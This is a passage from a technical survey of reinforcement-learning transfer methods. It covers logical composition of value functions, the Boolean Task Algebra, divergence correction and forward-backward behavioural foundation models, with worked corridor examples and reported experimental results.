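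The paper's experiments measured how much of the gap between the reference policy and the optimal one each method closed on held-out rewards. In a simple grid, the paper's features closed 87% of the gap, compared with 47% for the next-best method. They closed 64% in a four-room maze and 30% in a taxi task. Results on a second set of rewards were mixed, with 51% in the four-room maze against 90% for the best alternative. The agent takes only one improvement step from a single reference policy, so even perfect features wouldn't guarantee an optimal policy.

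## Combining goal-reaching skills with logical operators

A weighted sum of features can't express every instruction. Suppose one feature marks places with a coffee machine and another marks places with a printer. Weights of (1, 1) give a reward of 2 at a place with both, but a place with only one still earns 1, and an agent that is already next to a coffee machine may settle for that. Someone who needs a place with both wants the logical "and" of the two features. Ideally, an agent that has solved the coffee task and the printer task separately could combine its stored values with the same logic that combines the tasks. This works exactly for "or" under fairly strict conditions, but "and" and "not" require the agent to store more than ordinary values.

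### Adding desirabilities

The first exact result concerns linearly solvable MDPs, where the agent pays to deviate from a default way of moving and the desirability z = exp(−v) solves a linear equation. Take several such tasks with the same default moves, the same step costs and the same exits, which differ only in the final cost f_k(x) of leaving by exit x. In 2009, Todorov, in *Compositionality of optimal control laws*, considered new tasks with the final cost

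f(x) = −log Σ w_k exp(−f_k(x)).

The new desirability at every exit is then the weighted sum Σ w_k z_k. Because the equation is linear, the same sum holds in every other state.

In the seven-cell corridor, suppose the default policy moves left or right with equal probability, and each step costs 0.223. In one task, leaving by cell 0 is free and leaving by cell 6 is infinitely costly. In the other, these exit costs are reversed. The desirability of cell 2 is 0.249 in the first task and 0.059 in the second. Adding these with both weights equal to 1 gives 0.308 for a new task in which both exits are free. Solving the new task from scratch gives the same value.

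The new policy is a mixture of the old ones, in which policy k has the share w_k z_k / Σ w_j z_j. The policy for the left exit has a share of 81% in cell 2 but only 19% in cell 4, so an agent pushed across the middle switches targets. Todorov's simulated arm did the same with two targets. It reached for one depending on where the hand started, and switched if something knocked the hand off course. Todorov also looked for a small set of solutions that could be combined to build many others. In an area with 4,163 exit states, 40 to 70 solutions were enough for nearly optimal control except close to the boundary.

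This result holds even when moves are random, because the agent chooses the probabilities of the next states. *Linearly Solvable Optimal Control* (Dvijotham and Todorov, 2012) gives the general requirement that the noise and the controls act in the same subspace. A robot that picks one of four actions on a slippery floor doesn't meet this requirement.

### "Or" for agents that choose actions

Van Niekerk, James and colleagues (2019), in *Composing Value Functions in Reinforcement Learning*, proved a similar result for agents that choose actions and receive a penalty for straying from a reference policy. The penalty is proportional to a temperature τ. If the weights are non-negative and sum to 1, the combined Q-function is

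Q(s, a) = τ log Σ w_k exp(Q_k(s, a)/τ),

and it is optimal for the task whose terminal rewards combine by the same formula. The tasks must share their terminal states and differ in reward only there, and every action must have a certain outcome.

As τ falls to zero, the penalty disappears and the formula becomes a plain maximum, Q = max Q_k. The weights also stop mattering: a weight of 0.1 lowers a task's value in the formula by 2.3 when τ is 1, but only by 0.023 when τ is 0.01. Taking the maximum makes sense for an ordinary agent whose moves have predictable outcomes, since the best way to reach A or B is to go to whichever is worth more from its current state.

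The maximum resembles GPI but uses different inputs. GPI compares the old policies' values under the new reward, whereas here the agent compares the optimal values it stored under the old rewards. The agent doesn't have to re-evaluate the old policies, and the resulting policy is optimal rather than just no worse than the old ones.

Van Niekerk and colleagues tested this in a small video game that the agent sees as 84-by-84-pixel images. The game has six objects, a square and a circle in each of three colours. After learning to collect purple objects and blue objects separately, the agent took the maximum of the two networks' outputs and walked to the nearest object of either colour, without further training.

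### Why "and" is harder

"And" here means that a single place satisfies both conditions. It doesn't cover the office errand of collecting both coffee and mail, which involves two places and needs memory.

Suppose the corridor has a coffee machine in cell 0, a printer in cell 3 and one of each in cell 6. Each move gives a reward of −0.1, and there is no discounting. In any of these three cells, the agent can end the episode with a "finish" action, which gives a reward of 2 if the cell counts for the task and −0.1 if it doesn't. The table gives the Q-values of the two moves from cell 2.

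| Task or combination | Step left | Step right |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee (cells 0 and 6 count) | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Printer (cells 3 and 6 count) | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| Average of the two | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| Minimum of the two | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Coffee and printer (only cell 6 counts) | 1.4 | 1.6 |

In *Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Haarnoja, Pong and colleagues (2018) used the average. They argued that "and" is more useful than "or" in robotics, where a robot has to reach a target while avoiding an obstacle. They combined skills this way on a real arm, which stacked Lego blocks while avoiding a tower of them. The average can overestimate the return on the combined task but never underestimate it, because it assumes the agent can collect the best return of both tasks at once. For entropy-regularised policies, Haarnoja and colleagues proved that the loss is small if the two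 old policies mostly agree. In the corridor they disagree, since from cell 2 the coffee policy goes left and the printer policy goes right. The averages for the two directions tie at 1.75, so the agent has no reason to prefer the correct one.

Hunt, Barreto and colleagues (2018), in *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction*, worked out exactly how much to subtract. If the new reward is b times the first plus 1 − b times the second, the optimal Q-function is

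Q = bQ₁ + (1 − b)Q₂ − C,

where the correction C satisfies a recursion of its own:

C(s, a) = −αγ E[ log Σ π₁(a′ | s′)^b π₂(a′ | s′)^(1−b) exp(−C(s′, a′)/α) ].

Here α is the weight of the entropy bonus, and the sum runs over the next actions. If the two policies are the same everywhere, the sum is 1 and C is zero. If one policy steps left with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, then with b = ½ the sum without the exponential is 0.6. With α = γ = 1, that one disagreement lowers the value by −log 0.6 = 0.51. The agent can learn C without trying the new task, but it must do so in advance, which becomes much harder with more than two tasks. Adamczyk and colleagues extend the idea to any function that combines the rewards, again with a correction the agent must learn.

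Even a perfect correction solves the task with the averaged reward, which isn't quite the same as the "and" task. In the corridor, averaging gives cell 6 a reward of 2 and the other two stations 0.95 each. If the station with both machines were at least 11 moves farther away than one of the others, the optimal agent would go to a station with coffee but no printer.

The minimum of the rewards has no such problem, because only cell 6 earns 2. But the minimum of the stored Q-values doesn't give the optimal values for that reward. *Bounding the Optimal Value Function in Compositional Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that it is an upper bound on those values. In the table, it is exact for stepping right but 0.3 too high for stepping left, so the agent steps left into cell 1. There the minimum is higher for stepping right, so the agent paces between cells 1 and 2 forever.

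No other formula for combining ordinary values would do better. At a terminal state the value equals the reward, so any rule that combines values exactly must be the rule that combines the rewards, as *Leveraging Prior Knowledge in Reinforcement Learning via Double-Sided Bounds* (2023) points out for the entropy-regularised case. If "and" is defined by the minimum, the only candidate is therefore the minimum of the values. But the values lack the information needed. From cell 2, the coffee task's value of 1.8 describes the way to cell 0 and the printer task's value of 1.9 describes the way to cell 3, so neither value gives the distance to cell 6.

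### Extended values and the Boolean Task Algebra

Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman (2020), in *A Boolean Task Algebra For Reinforcement Learning*, solved this by storing a value for every goal and not only for the nearest one that counts. Their theory makes four assumptions about the tasks:

- They share their states, actions and transition probabilities.
- Every action has a certain outcome.
- Their rewards differ only at a shared set of terminal goals.
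- Only two terminal rewards are possible, a high one, r_U, for goals that count and a low one, r_∅, for the rest.

An extended value function takes a goal g as an extra input. While the agent pursues g, it receives the task's usual rewards, except that ending the episode at any other goal incurs a penalty large enough to outweigh anything it could gain by stopping early. Nangue Tasse and colleagues set this penalty to at most (r_MIN − r_MAX)D, where r_MIN and r_MAX are the lowest and highest possible rewards and D is the number of steps between the two states that are farthest apart. In the corridor, this bound is −2.1 × 6 = −12.6.

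The penalty makes the agent go to g even if g doesn't count for the task. The route is therefore the same in every task, and the extended Q-value has two parts:

Q̄(s, g, a) = (rewards on the way to g) + (terminal reward of g).

The first part is the same for all tasks, and the second depends on what the user wants. Maximising Q̄ over the goals gives the ordinary Q-value.

Two special tasks complete the construction. Every goal counts in the universal task U, and none counts in the empty task ∅. The operators then have the same form for terminal rewards and for extended values:

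| Operator | Terminal reward | Extended Q-value |
|---|---|---|
| not M | r_U + r_∅ − r_M | Q̄_U + Q̄_∅ − Q̄_M |
| M₁ or M₂ | max(r₁, r₂) | max(Q̄₁, Q̄₂) |
| M₁ and M₂ | min(r₁, r₂) | min(Q̄₁, Q̄₂) |

The main theorem is that combining the rewards and then solving the new task gives the same extended values as solving the old tasks and then combining their values. This correspondence is called a homomorphism. It holds because the tasks share the same route to each goal g. If G stands for the rewards on the way to g, then min(G + r₁, G + r₂) = G + min(r₁, r₂), and the same goes for the maximum. For "not", (G + r_U) + (G + r_∅) − (G + r_M) = G + (r_U + r_∅ − r_M). Because each step is exact, the agent can apply the operators repeatedly and evaluate a formula of any length.

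The match needs only the first three assumptions. The fourth makes the operators satisfy the laws of logic. If a goal had a third reward level, halfway between the other two, "not" would leave its reward unchanged, and "coffee and not coffee" would give that halfway reward instead of the lowest one.

In the corridor, these are the extended values of heading for each station from cell 2:

| Task | Cell 0 | Cell 3 | Cell 6 | The agent finishes in |
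|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 1.8 | −0.2 | 1.6 | cell 0 |
| Printer | −0.3 | 1.9 | 1.6 | cell 3 |
| Coffee or printer | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.6 | cell 3 |
| Coffee and printer | −0.3 | −0.2 | 1.6 | cell 6 |
| Not coffee | −0.3 | 1.9 | −0.5 | cell 3 |

The minimum now sends the agent to cell 6. But the agent gives no warning if an instruction is impossible. For "coffee and not coffee", all three values are negative, and the agent walks to cell 3 and finishes there because failing there loses the least reward.

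"Not" also has a narrower meaning than in ordinary speech. It restricts where the agent may finish, but not where it may walk. An agent told to finish somewhere without a printer can still walk through cell 3. Making the agent avoid a place on the way would require a different step reward there, which the third assumption forbids.

### Sixteen tasks from two

Nangue Tasse and colleagues first tested the algebra in Four Rooms, a grid world with a goal in the centre of each of four connected rooms. Each move gives a reward of −0.1, reaching a goal gives 2, and the agent must choose a "stay" action to finish. The agent learned two base tasks, reaching either of the top rooms and reaching either of the left rooms. By combining these, it could solve tasks such as "top or left but not both" and "neither top nor left". The only goal in the latter task is in the bottom-right room, which was not a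 target in either base task.

With K base tasks, the algebra can express up to 2^(2^K) tasks, which is 16 when K is 2. Using only "or" gives 2^K − 1 tasks, which is 3 when K is 2. Two yes-or-no questions (top? left?) give each of the four rooms its own combination of answers. Each task is a subset of these rooms, and four rooms have 2⁴ = 16 subsets.

Learning extended values takes more experience than learning ordinary ones, by a roughly constant factor in these tests, because the agent has to learn to reach every goal. The extra experience is worthwhile when there are many goals. In a version of Four Rooms with 40 goals, the agent needed seven base tasks, while the method that can only combine tasks with "or" needed 40.

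The second test used the video game with six objects. A neural network received the current image and an image of the goal. After learning to collect blue objects and to collect squares, the agent could collect objects that were blue or square, objects that were both, or objects that were exactly one of the two. These two base tasks don't distinguish the beige square from the purple square, or the beige circle from the purple circle. The operators can therefore produce only 16 of the 64 possible subsets of the six objects, and can't select the beige circle alone.

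### Two value functions are enough

The division into a shared route and a terminal reward makes most of the base tasks unnecessary. For any one goal, only two sets of values are possible, one if the goal counts and another if it doesn't. A slice of an extended value function holds the values of all states and actions for one goal. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof (2026), in *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra*, prove that every optimal extended value function therefore consists of slices from just two such functions, those of the universal and empty tasks. They credit Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2022) with noticing this. To build the values for a new task, the agent copies the universal slice for each goal that counts and the empty slice for each of the others.

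In the table above, every number in the column for cell 0 is either 1.8 or −0.3, and the instruction only determines which one to use. The agent can therefore apply the logical operators to sets of goals before it looks up any values. "Or" is the union of two sets, "and" is their intersection, and "not" is the complement.

For n goals, the agent has to learn only two value functions instead of 2 + ⌈log₂ n⌉, and it replaces arithmetic on large tables with copying. It can learn them from any two tasks in which each goal counts in exactly one, so they needn't be the universal and empty tasks. In the video game, two such functions are enough for all 64 subsets, including the beige circle.

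One function would be enough if the two terminal rewards are known, because the two slices differ by the constant r_U − r_∅ for every goal the agent can reach. In the corridor, this constant is 2.1. In effect, the agent stores the total penalty along the best route to each goal, much like the table of distances behind a library of shortest-path policies. The operators determine which goals to compare, and the agent then heads for the one with the lowest penalty.

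Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof compared their method with the original in grids of 4, 9 and 16 rooms, with 4, 8 and 16 goals. Both methods became optimal with enough training, but theirs did so sooner. They suspect that taking the minimum or maximum hurts performance before the values have converged, because the result can mix entries from different slices. In the video game, the original method needed fewer training steps per function but more in total, since it had more functions to learn. Extra base tasks did not improve the final results in either environment.

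### When moves are random

The theory assumes that actions are deterministic, and van Niekerk and colleagues give a one-step example where "or" fails when they are not. The goals are red, purple and blue. Action a leads to purple with probability 0.8 and to each of the others with probability 0.1. Action b does the same for blue. Action c leads to purple or blue with probability 0.5 each and never to red. Action a is best if only purple is rewarded, and b is best if only blue is. If both are rewarded, c is best because it always succeeds. But "or" takes the maximum of each action's stored values, which is 0.8 for a and b and 0.5 for c, so the agent picks a or b and fails one time in ten.

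Taking the maximum amounts to choosing a goal before acting. An agent that accepts either goal can wait to see where it ends up, so it should add the probabilities of purple and blue, but the maximum discards one of them. Extended values don't solve this, because the slice for purple penalises arriving at blue, which lowers c's estimated value further.

Storing the values of a few more tasks doesn't help in general either. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof construct a problem where every non-empty set of goals needs a different action. With two goals, A and B, the actions are like taking a taxi to A, a taxi to B, or a shuttle that goes to one of them at random. Either taxi costs 0.5, the shuttle costs 0.125, and reaching a goal in the set earns 1.

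| Goals that count | Taxi to A | Taxi to B | Shuttle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.375 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| A or B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.875 |

Each row has a different best choice. An agent following the composed values would take the taxi in the last row, for a return of 0.5 instead of 0.875. With n goals, the construction has one vehicle for each non-empty set of goals. A vehicle that serves k goals carries a penalty of 0.5/k² and takes the agent to one of them at random. A vehicle that serves too few goals has a larger penalty than necessary, and one that serves too many may go to a goal that doesn't count. The best choice is therefore the vehicle that serves exactly the goals that count. This gives 2^n − 1 different best actions, or 65,535 for 16 goals. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof conclude that no rule can be optimal in general if it takes a maximum or a weighted average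 over the Q-functions of only a few policies.

This is a worst case, and it requires an enormous number of actions. An agent with five actions can't have more than five different best actions in any one state. But its best route can still depend on the whole set of goals. For example, it may do best to walk between two acceptable goals, because a slip in either direction would bring it closer to one of them.

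Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof also measured the loss in a more ordinary setting, their grids of rooms, where they made the agent sometimes slip and move in a direction it did not intend. They varied the probability of a slip from 0 to 0.5 and retrained all the value functions for each probability. With 16 goals, they evaluated 682 tasks. Both methods stayed close to the optimal return when slips were rare and fell below it when slips were common, and the original method fell further.

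The gap between the two methods was largest for formulas with many negations. In a task where reaching a goal gives a reward of 2, the original method's return at a slip probability of 0.5 was lower by 0.85 on average when about half of the terms were negated, and by 1.34 when 60% to 80% were. At slip probabilities up to 0.2, the average difference stayed below 0.2. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof attribute the gap to estimation errors. "Not" adds and subtracts three learned values, each with its own error, while copying a slice adds no new error. In the video game, where only one of five test tasks contained a negation, the two methods did equally well, but below the optimum.

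### How much the assumptions matter

Nangue Tasse and colleagues wrote in 2020 that the assumptions "can be violated with minimal impact". They tested slippery moves, rewards on the way to the goal, and tasks with different terminal states, and measured the returns of all 16 tasks in Four Rooms over 100,000 episodes. Most of the composed policies were optimal or very close to it.

The newer results support this for occasional slips, but the original tests were fairly easy. They had only four goals, and the rewards along the way added at most 0.1 per step, compared with 2 for reaching a goal. In both the original tests and the 2026 experiments, slips affected only the agent's movements, not the "stay" action that ended the episode, so a slip could delay the agent but never make it finish at the wrong goal. The agent also chose again after every step, so if it slipped towards another acceptable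 goal, it could go there instead. It lost only the benefit of planning for such lucky slips in advance.

In the coloured-goal and shuttle examples, chance determines where the episode ends, and the loss is much larger. In the shuttle example, it is 43% of the optimal return even when the values are perfectly accurate. A designer should therefore check whether randomness can end the episode at the wrong goal, as well as how often the robot slips. According to Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof, the 2022 paper extends the algebra to random transitions, but with only approximate guarantees.

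### Which changes of grounding the algebra covers

The algebra works well when a change affects only which of the known goals are rewarded. If the coffee machine in cell 0 swaps places with the printer in cell 3, the routes stay the same and only the labels of those two cells change. The agent looks up which cells now have the label "coffee", finds cells 3 and 6, and copies the universal slices for them. This takes no training, and the result is optimal if moves are deterministic.

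The agent can also handle goals with different reward sizes, although this requires more than logical operators. Because the penalty for the route is separate from the terminal reward, an agent whose moves have deterministic outcomes can subtract the route penalty from each goal's new reward and choose the goal with the highest total. For example, it could walk farther to reach a station with better coffee.

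If the coffee machine moves to cell 4, however, the agent has no slice for it. No formula over cells 0, 3 and 6 can produce one, so the agent has to learn the routes to cell 4. As with stored shortest-path policies, the designer has to include every possible location from the beginning.

New step costs are worse, because they can make every slice wrong at once. Suppose that, in the original layout, a wet floor raises the cost of moving from cell 4 to 5 and from 5 to 6 to 1 each. An agent in cell 3 that wants coffee still values both directions at 1.7, since cells 0 and 6 are each three moves away, but going right is now worth only −0.1. A blocked passage has the same effect. In both cases, nothing in the choice of goals shows that the values are wrong.

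The algebra also can't express order, since the episode ends at the first goal. In their video game, Van Niekerk and colleagues let the episode continue after each object, and the agent collected all six, always heading for whichever looked best at the time. Collecting them in a prescribed order requires changing the set of goals after each one, and Skill Machines add a way to do this.

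## Training one family of policies for any reward

Generalised policy improvement (GPI) and the logical operators can't produce a route to a place that the stored policies and values don't cover. The alternative is to train a single network on so many rewards that it can act on almost any new one. The network takes a vector z as an extra input, and each z selects a different policy. Such a model is called a behavioural foundation model if it is trained on recorded behaviour without rewards and then used for many tasks.

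### Policies indexed by reward weights

Borsa, Barreto and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Successor Features Approximators*, start from ordinary successor features, where a stored policy's value under reward weights w is ψ · w. Every weight vector z has an optimal policy π_z, so z can serve as that policy's name. One network ψ(s, a, z) can then predict the successor features of all these policies, and the value of policy π_z under weights w is

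Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a, z) · w.

For a new task w, the agent sets z = w and takes the action with the highest ψ(s, a, w) · w. It no longer has to compare the policies in a library.

Training draws random weights w and fits ψ(s, a, w) to the successor-feature recursion, where the next action is the best one for w according to the current network. The features of a recorded step don't depend on the task, so the same step can be used to train ψ for every w.

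Setting z = w relies on the network to interpolate between the weights it trained on. Borsa and colleagues point out that this assumes that solutions change smoothly with the task, which isn't entirely true even in the seven-cell corridor. With the left reward fixed at 1, an agent that steps left from cell 2 will continue left from cell 1 if the right reward R is below 1.524, and turn round if it is above. As R passes 1.524, the successor features for stepping left jump from (0.9, 0) to (0, 0.59), although the value is 0.9 just before and just after. A network that smooths over the jump underestimates the value on both sides of it.

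GPI can serve as a safeguard, because the agent can compare several values of z under the new weights w. The agent can use w as the only candidate and rely on interpolation alone, use the training weights and perform ordinary GPI, or use both. Borsa and colleagues' bound has one term for the distance from w to the nearest candidate and another for the largest error in ψ among the candidates. Including w makes the first term zero but can increase the second, since the network may never have trained near w.

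This replaces the library but not the features, which someone still has to choose in advance.

### Learning the features as well

Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, predict visits to states instead of totals of chosen features. Their forward-backward representation consists of two learned functions, each of which outputs d numbers. F(s, a, z) describes where the agent will go if it takes action a in state s and then follows π_z. B(s′) describes the ways of reaching s′. Their product approximates the expected discounted visits to s′:

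M(s, a, s′) ≈ (F(s, a, z) · B(s′)) ρ(s′).

Here ρ(s′) is the share of s′ in the training data, so F · B measures how much more often the policy visits a state than the data do. This also works in continuous spaces, where the expected number of visits to any exact point is usually zero. (Touati and Ollivier let B depend on the action too, but most later versions use the state alone.)

The policy for z takes the action that maximises F(s, a, z) · z. Once a reward r arrives, the agent computes

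z_r = average of B(s) r(s) over the training data

and follows the policy for z_r.

To see why this works, recall that a policy's value is the sum over all states of expected visits times reward. Replacing the visits with the factorised form gives

Q(s, a) = Σ (F(s, a, z) · B(s′)) ρ(s′) r(s′) = F(s, a, z) · z_r

for every policy π_z. When z = z_r, this is F(s, a, z_r) · z_r, which is exactly what that policy maximises in each state. The policy therefore always takes the best action according to its own Q-function. No single deviation can improve it, so by the same test that decides whether an old policy is still optimal, it is optimal. Touati and Ollivier's theorem follows: if the factorisation is exact for every z, the policy for z_r is optimal for every bounded reward r. Unlike the exact results for logical composition, the theorem doesn't require predictable moves, because M already includes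 the transition probabilities.

The corridor can be represented exactly by giving B(s′) one entry per cell, with 1/ρ(s′) in the entry for s′ and zeros elsewhere. Then z_r is the list of rewards, and F(s, a, z) is the list of expected visits under the best policy for that list. If the only reward is 1 in cell 6, the list for stepping right from cell 2 has 1 at cell 3, 0.9 at cell 4, 0.81 at cell 5 and 0.729 at cell 6. The dot product of this list with z_r is 0.729. Stepping left gives 0.59, so the agent steps right.

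This version saves no work, since F has to contain the solution for every possible reward. Touati and Ollivier prove that an exact factorisation exists in any finite environment if the dimension d exceeds the number of state-action pairs, but the method is useful only if a network can approximate that factorisation with a much smaller d.

### The training loss

Training needs a recorded step (s, a, s′), a random z, the action a′ that π_z takes in s′, and another state s⁺ drawn independently from the data. The predicted visits to s⁺ should equal one visit if s′ is s⁺, plus γ times the visits predicted from s′ onwards. Squaring the difference and dropping a constant gives

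L = E[ (F(s, a, z) · B(s⁺) − γ F̄(s′, a′, z) · B̄(s⁺))² ] − 2 E[ F(s, a, z) · B(s′) ].

The bars mark slowly updated copies of the networks, which stay fixed during each update. The first term makes predictions consistent from one step to the next. On its own, it would be zero if F and B were zero everywhere. The second term prevents this by raising the prediction for the state that the agent has just reached. Every recorded step reaches some state, so every step contributes, whereas an agent with a reward at only one goal gets no direct signal from most of its steps. (This version starts counting at s′, while Touati and Ollivier's original starts at s.)

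Doubling B and halving F changes no prediction, so an extra loss term fixes the scale by keeping the entries of B uncorrelated and equally large. If actions are continuous, another network learns to choose the action that maximises F · z. F and the policies depend on each other, so training adjusts both to make them consistent. As is usual when a method learns from its own predictions, the loss doesn't measure how far those predictions are from the true values.

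### What too few dimensions discard

With a small d, the agent has to compress the whole reward function into d numbers, and it treats any reward that is uncorrelated with B as zero. Suppose an agent stands in a hall with three doors, each leading to a room where the episode ends, and each room appears equally often in the training data. Predicting the outcome exactly takes three dimensions. The table shows two of the best possible two-dimensional representations.

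| Door | True chances (left, middle, right room) | First representation | Second representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | ⅔, −⅓, −⅓ |
| Middle | 0, 1, 0 | 0, ½, ½ | −⅓, ⅔, −⅓ |
| Right | 0, 0, 1 | 0, ½, ½ | −⅓, −⅓, ⅔ |

The first representation gives the middle and right rooms the same B. If the coffee is in the middle room, the doors to those two rooms both have an estimated value of ½, and the agent may choose the wrong one. If the reward is 1 in the middle room and −1 in the right room, z is zero and all three doors have the same estimated value.

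The second representation predicts negative chances, which is impossible, but it picks the correct door for every reward. It only subtracts the average reward from all three values, which leaves their order unchanged. Yet both representations have a training loss of −2, compared with −3 for the exact one, so the loss gives no reason to prefer the one that acts correctly. (Losing the average would matter in a task where the agent can choose how long to continue, because a constant reward per step then affects its choice.)

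Touati and Ollivier found that in larger environments the agent mostly kept its long-range behaviour but confused rewards at nearby places. They tested the method in mazes, on a simulated robot arm and in the video game Ms. Pac-Man, and found that about 100 dimensions were enough for navigation.

They also show that if the errors in the predicted visits, added up over all states, are at most ε from any start, the policy's return is at most 3ε‖r‖/(1 − γ) below the optimum, where ‖r‖ is the largest reward in absolute value. In an endless task with γ = 0.9 and rewards of at most 1, the expected visits add up to 10, so a 1% error is 0.1 and the bound is 3 out of a possible return of 10. With γ = 0.99, a 1% error gives a bound of 300 when the highest possible return is 100, which is too loose to guarantee anything.

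### A moved goal is another reward

Moving the reward from cell 0 to cell 6 only changes z from B(0) to B(6). An agent that is told where the goal is can compute z without reward samples. To make the agent avoid certain places on the way to a goal, Touati and Ollivier subtract a multiple of B for each forbidden place from the goal's B. The Boolean task algebra can't express this, because its "not" restricts only where the agent finishes.

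Adding the B vectors of several goals gives more reward to goals that are rarer in the data, because B measures visits relative to the data. For example, if cell 6 appears a tenth as often in the data as cell 0, then z = B(0) + B(6) describes a reward ten times as large in cell 6 as in cell 0. Setting z to the average of B(s) r(s) over the data avoids this.

If the designer knows that rewards will depend only on the robot's position, B can take just the position as input, while F still takes the full state. The theorem then covers any function of the position, including nonlinear ones. For an office robot whose coffee machine might move anywhere, this greatly reduces what B has to represent.

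The designer no longer has to list the possible locations, but the training data have to cover them. If the data include no steps near the new coffee machine, training provides no basis for F to predict how to get there or for B to distinguish it from other places. The data also have to come from the current environment, since a newly blocked passage makes F's predictions wrong.

An agent that doesn't know the goal's location also needs reward samples. In *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling*, the agent receives the rewards of 5,120 random states for each test task. If the goal makes up one in 10,000 states in the data, a sample of that size misses it about 60% of the time, and z is then zero. If the location is known, supplying it directly is much safer.

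### Other ways to index the policies

Di Ventura and colleagues describe three alternatives that define z differently.

Proto successor measures represent the expected visits of every policy as one shared baseline plus a weighted sum of shared basis functions. Only the weights differ between policies, and they aren't linked to rewards during training. Given a reward, the agent searches for the weights with the highest return that don't predict a negative number of visits. Both the return and this constraint are linear in the weights, so the search is a linear programme, although in practice a penalty replaces the strict constraint. Training needs no rewards and no maximisation over actions, but the agent has more to compute at test time.

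Hilbert representations learn a map φ of the environment on which the distance between two points matches the travel time between them. Each z is a direction on this map, and the agent trains on the reward

r_z(s, s′) = (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z,

which is positive for moves in that direction. With Φ(s) = φ(s) · z, this reward equals [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′). The first part is potential-based shaping, so in a task that never ends the agent is really maximising Φ(s′), and it tries to get as far as possible in direction z and stay there. If the map of a long corridor is a straight line, z can only point left or right, and no fixed z makes the agent stop in the middle. For a new reward, the agent uses the z whose r_z fits the sampled rewards best.

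Functional reward encoding instead trains a network to compress a set of states and their rewards, in any order, into z. The network trains on three kinds of artificial reward: reaching a goal, weighted sums, and the outputs of random neural networks. A policy and value function that take z as input then train on the same kinds of reward. The encoding doesn't have to be linear, but how well it works depends on whether the new reward resembles the artificial ones.

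### Simulated bodies and training tasks

In *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (2022), Touati and colleagues set the test procedure that much of the later work follows. An agent first explores without any task reward and records its movements, and the method under test trains on this record. The researchers then provide the rewards for a sample of states, and the trained agent has to act without further training. The agent is usually a two-legged walker, a "cheetah", a quadruped or a point mass in a maze, and the tasks include standing, running and jumping.

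In practice, increasing d can make performance much worse, even though the theorem favours a large d. *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026) attributes this to the common practice of training on values of z drawn uniformly from a sphere. Most random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly unrelated to the behaviours the body can produce, so all policies earn nearly the same return. The paper proves that the variance of returns between policies, averaged over such tasks, is the total variance of the achievable behaviours divided by d. If the total stays the same, going from 50 to 1,000 dimensions cuts the variance by a factor of 20. Multiplying a reward by a small positive number doesn't change the optimal policy, but the network's errors don't shrink with the reward.

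The proposed solution derives the training tasks from the data. The method adds up the discounted features over a random stretch of recorded behaviour and scales the sum to length 1, which gives the task for which that stretch scores highest. A simple probability model fitted to many such vectors then supplies the values of z for training. With 50 dimensions and five runs per setting, this improved results in 13 of 15 comparisons and left the other two about the same, for an average improvement of 20%. With 750 or 1,000 dimensions, the original methods nearly failed on the cheetah and walker, while the new sampling still performed well. Mixing in uniformly random tasks usually made results worse. However, the test tasks were ordinary kinds of locomotion, for which recorded movement is a good guide. A goal in a place that rarely appears in the data would also be rare among the training tasks.

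### Humanoids, a robot dog and camera images

Random exploration rarely produces walking, so researchers working on humanoids have used recordings of people. *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Armengol Urpí et al., 2026) reports that Tirinzoni et al. (2025) used motion-capture data to guide both exploration and the learned policies of a simulated humanoid, and that BFM-Zero (2025) applied this approach to a real one. The simulated humanoid has 69 action variables and a state of 358 numbers. To imitate a recorded movement, the agent recomputes z at every step by averaging B over the next few poses, so the goal is in effect always changing.

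No comparable collection of recordings exists for four-legged robots. When Hu and colleagues let a simulated Unitree Go2 collect its own data by following random values of z, the data became less and less diverse, and the robot dragged its feet. Adding a penalty for unnatural movement stopped the dragging but made exploration even narrower, probably because standing still avoided the penalty.

Their solution picks states that the robot has rarely reached and sets z = B(s) to send it there. A density model estimates how common each state is, and the probability of choosing a state is inversely proportional to the square of its density. This method guides 80% of the exploration, and the rest stays random. To keep the density model accurate, they apply it only to the quantities that matter for the tests, such as horizontal velocity.

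The experiments covered 17 target velocities and 17 target orientations, with five training runs each. The new method had the highest average return on the velocities, mainly because the others did badly at high speeds, which were rare in their data. On the orientations, it matched the best alternative, doing better at steep angles but worse at slight ones. The policies worked on the real robot without further training. An operator with a joystick could make it walk forward with its body pitched at 15 degrees, or turn with its body at a height of 0.32 metres.

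In *Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that forward-backward and Hilbert representations do much worse when they receive camera images instead of joint positions and velocities. In a standing task, an image-based Hilbert agent still predicted rewards well, but its predicted values no longer tracked the actual returns. The image encoder was learning from the same loss as the successor features, and it often attended to irrelevant parts of the picture. Training the encoder separately, to predict how the image changes and which action caused the change, largely restored the link between predicted values and returns. An agent can therefore estimate the new reward correctly and still act badly because it predicts poorly where it will go.

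### Finding the reward by trying

So far, the agent has received either the goal or a set of reward samples. Sometimes nobody can calculate the reward for thousands of stored states, such as when it comes from a person's reactions, so the agent has to discover it by acting. *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) treats the choice of z as a bandit problem, balancing trying uncertain options against using the best one so far. After each reward, the agent updates its estimate of the reward weights by regression. It then uses each z's predicted successor features to pick the one that best combines a high estimated return with exposure to features whose weights are still uncertain.

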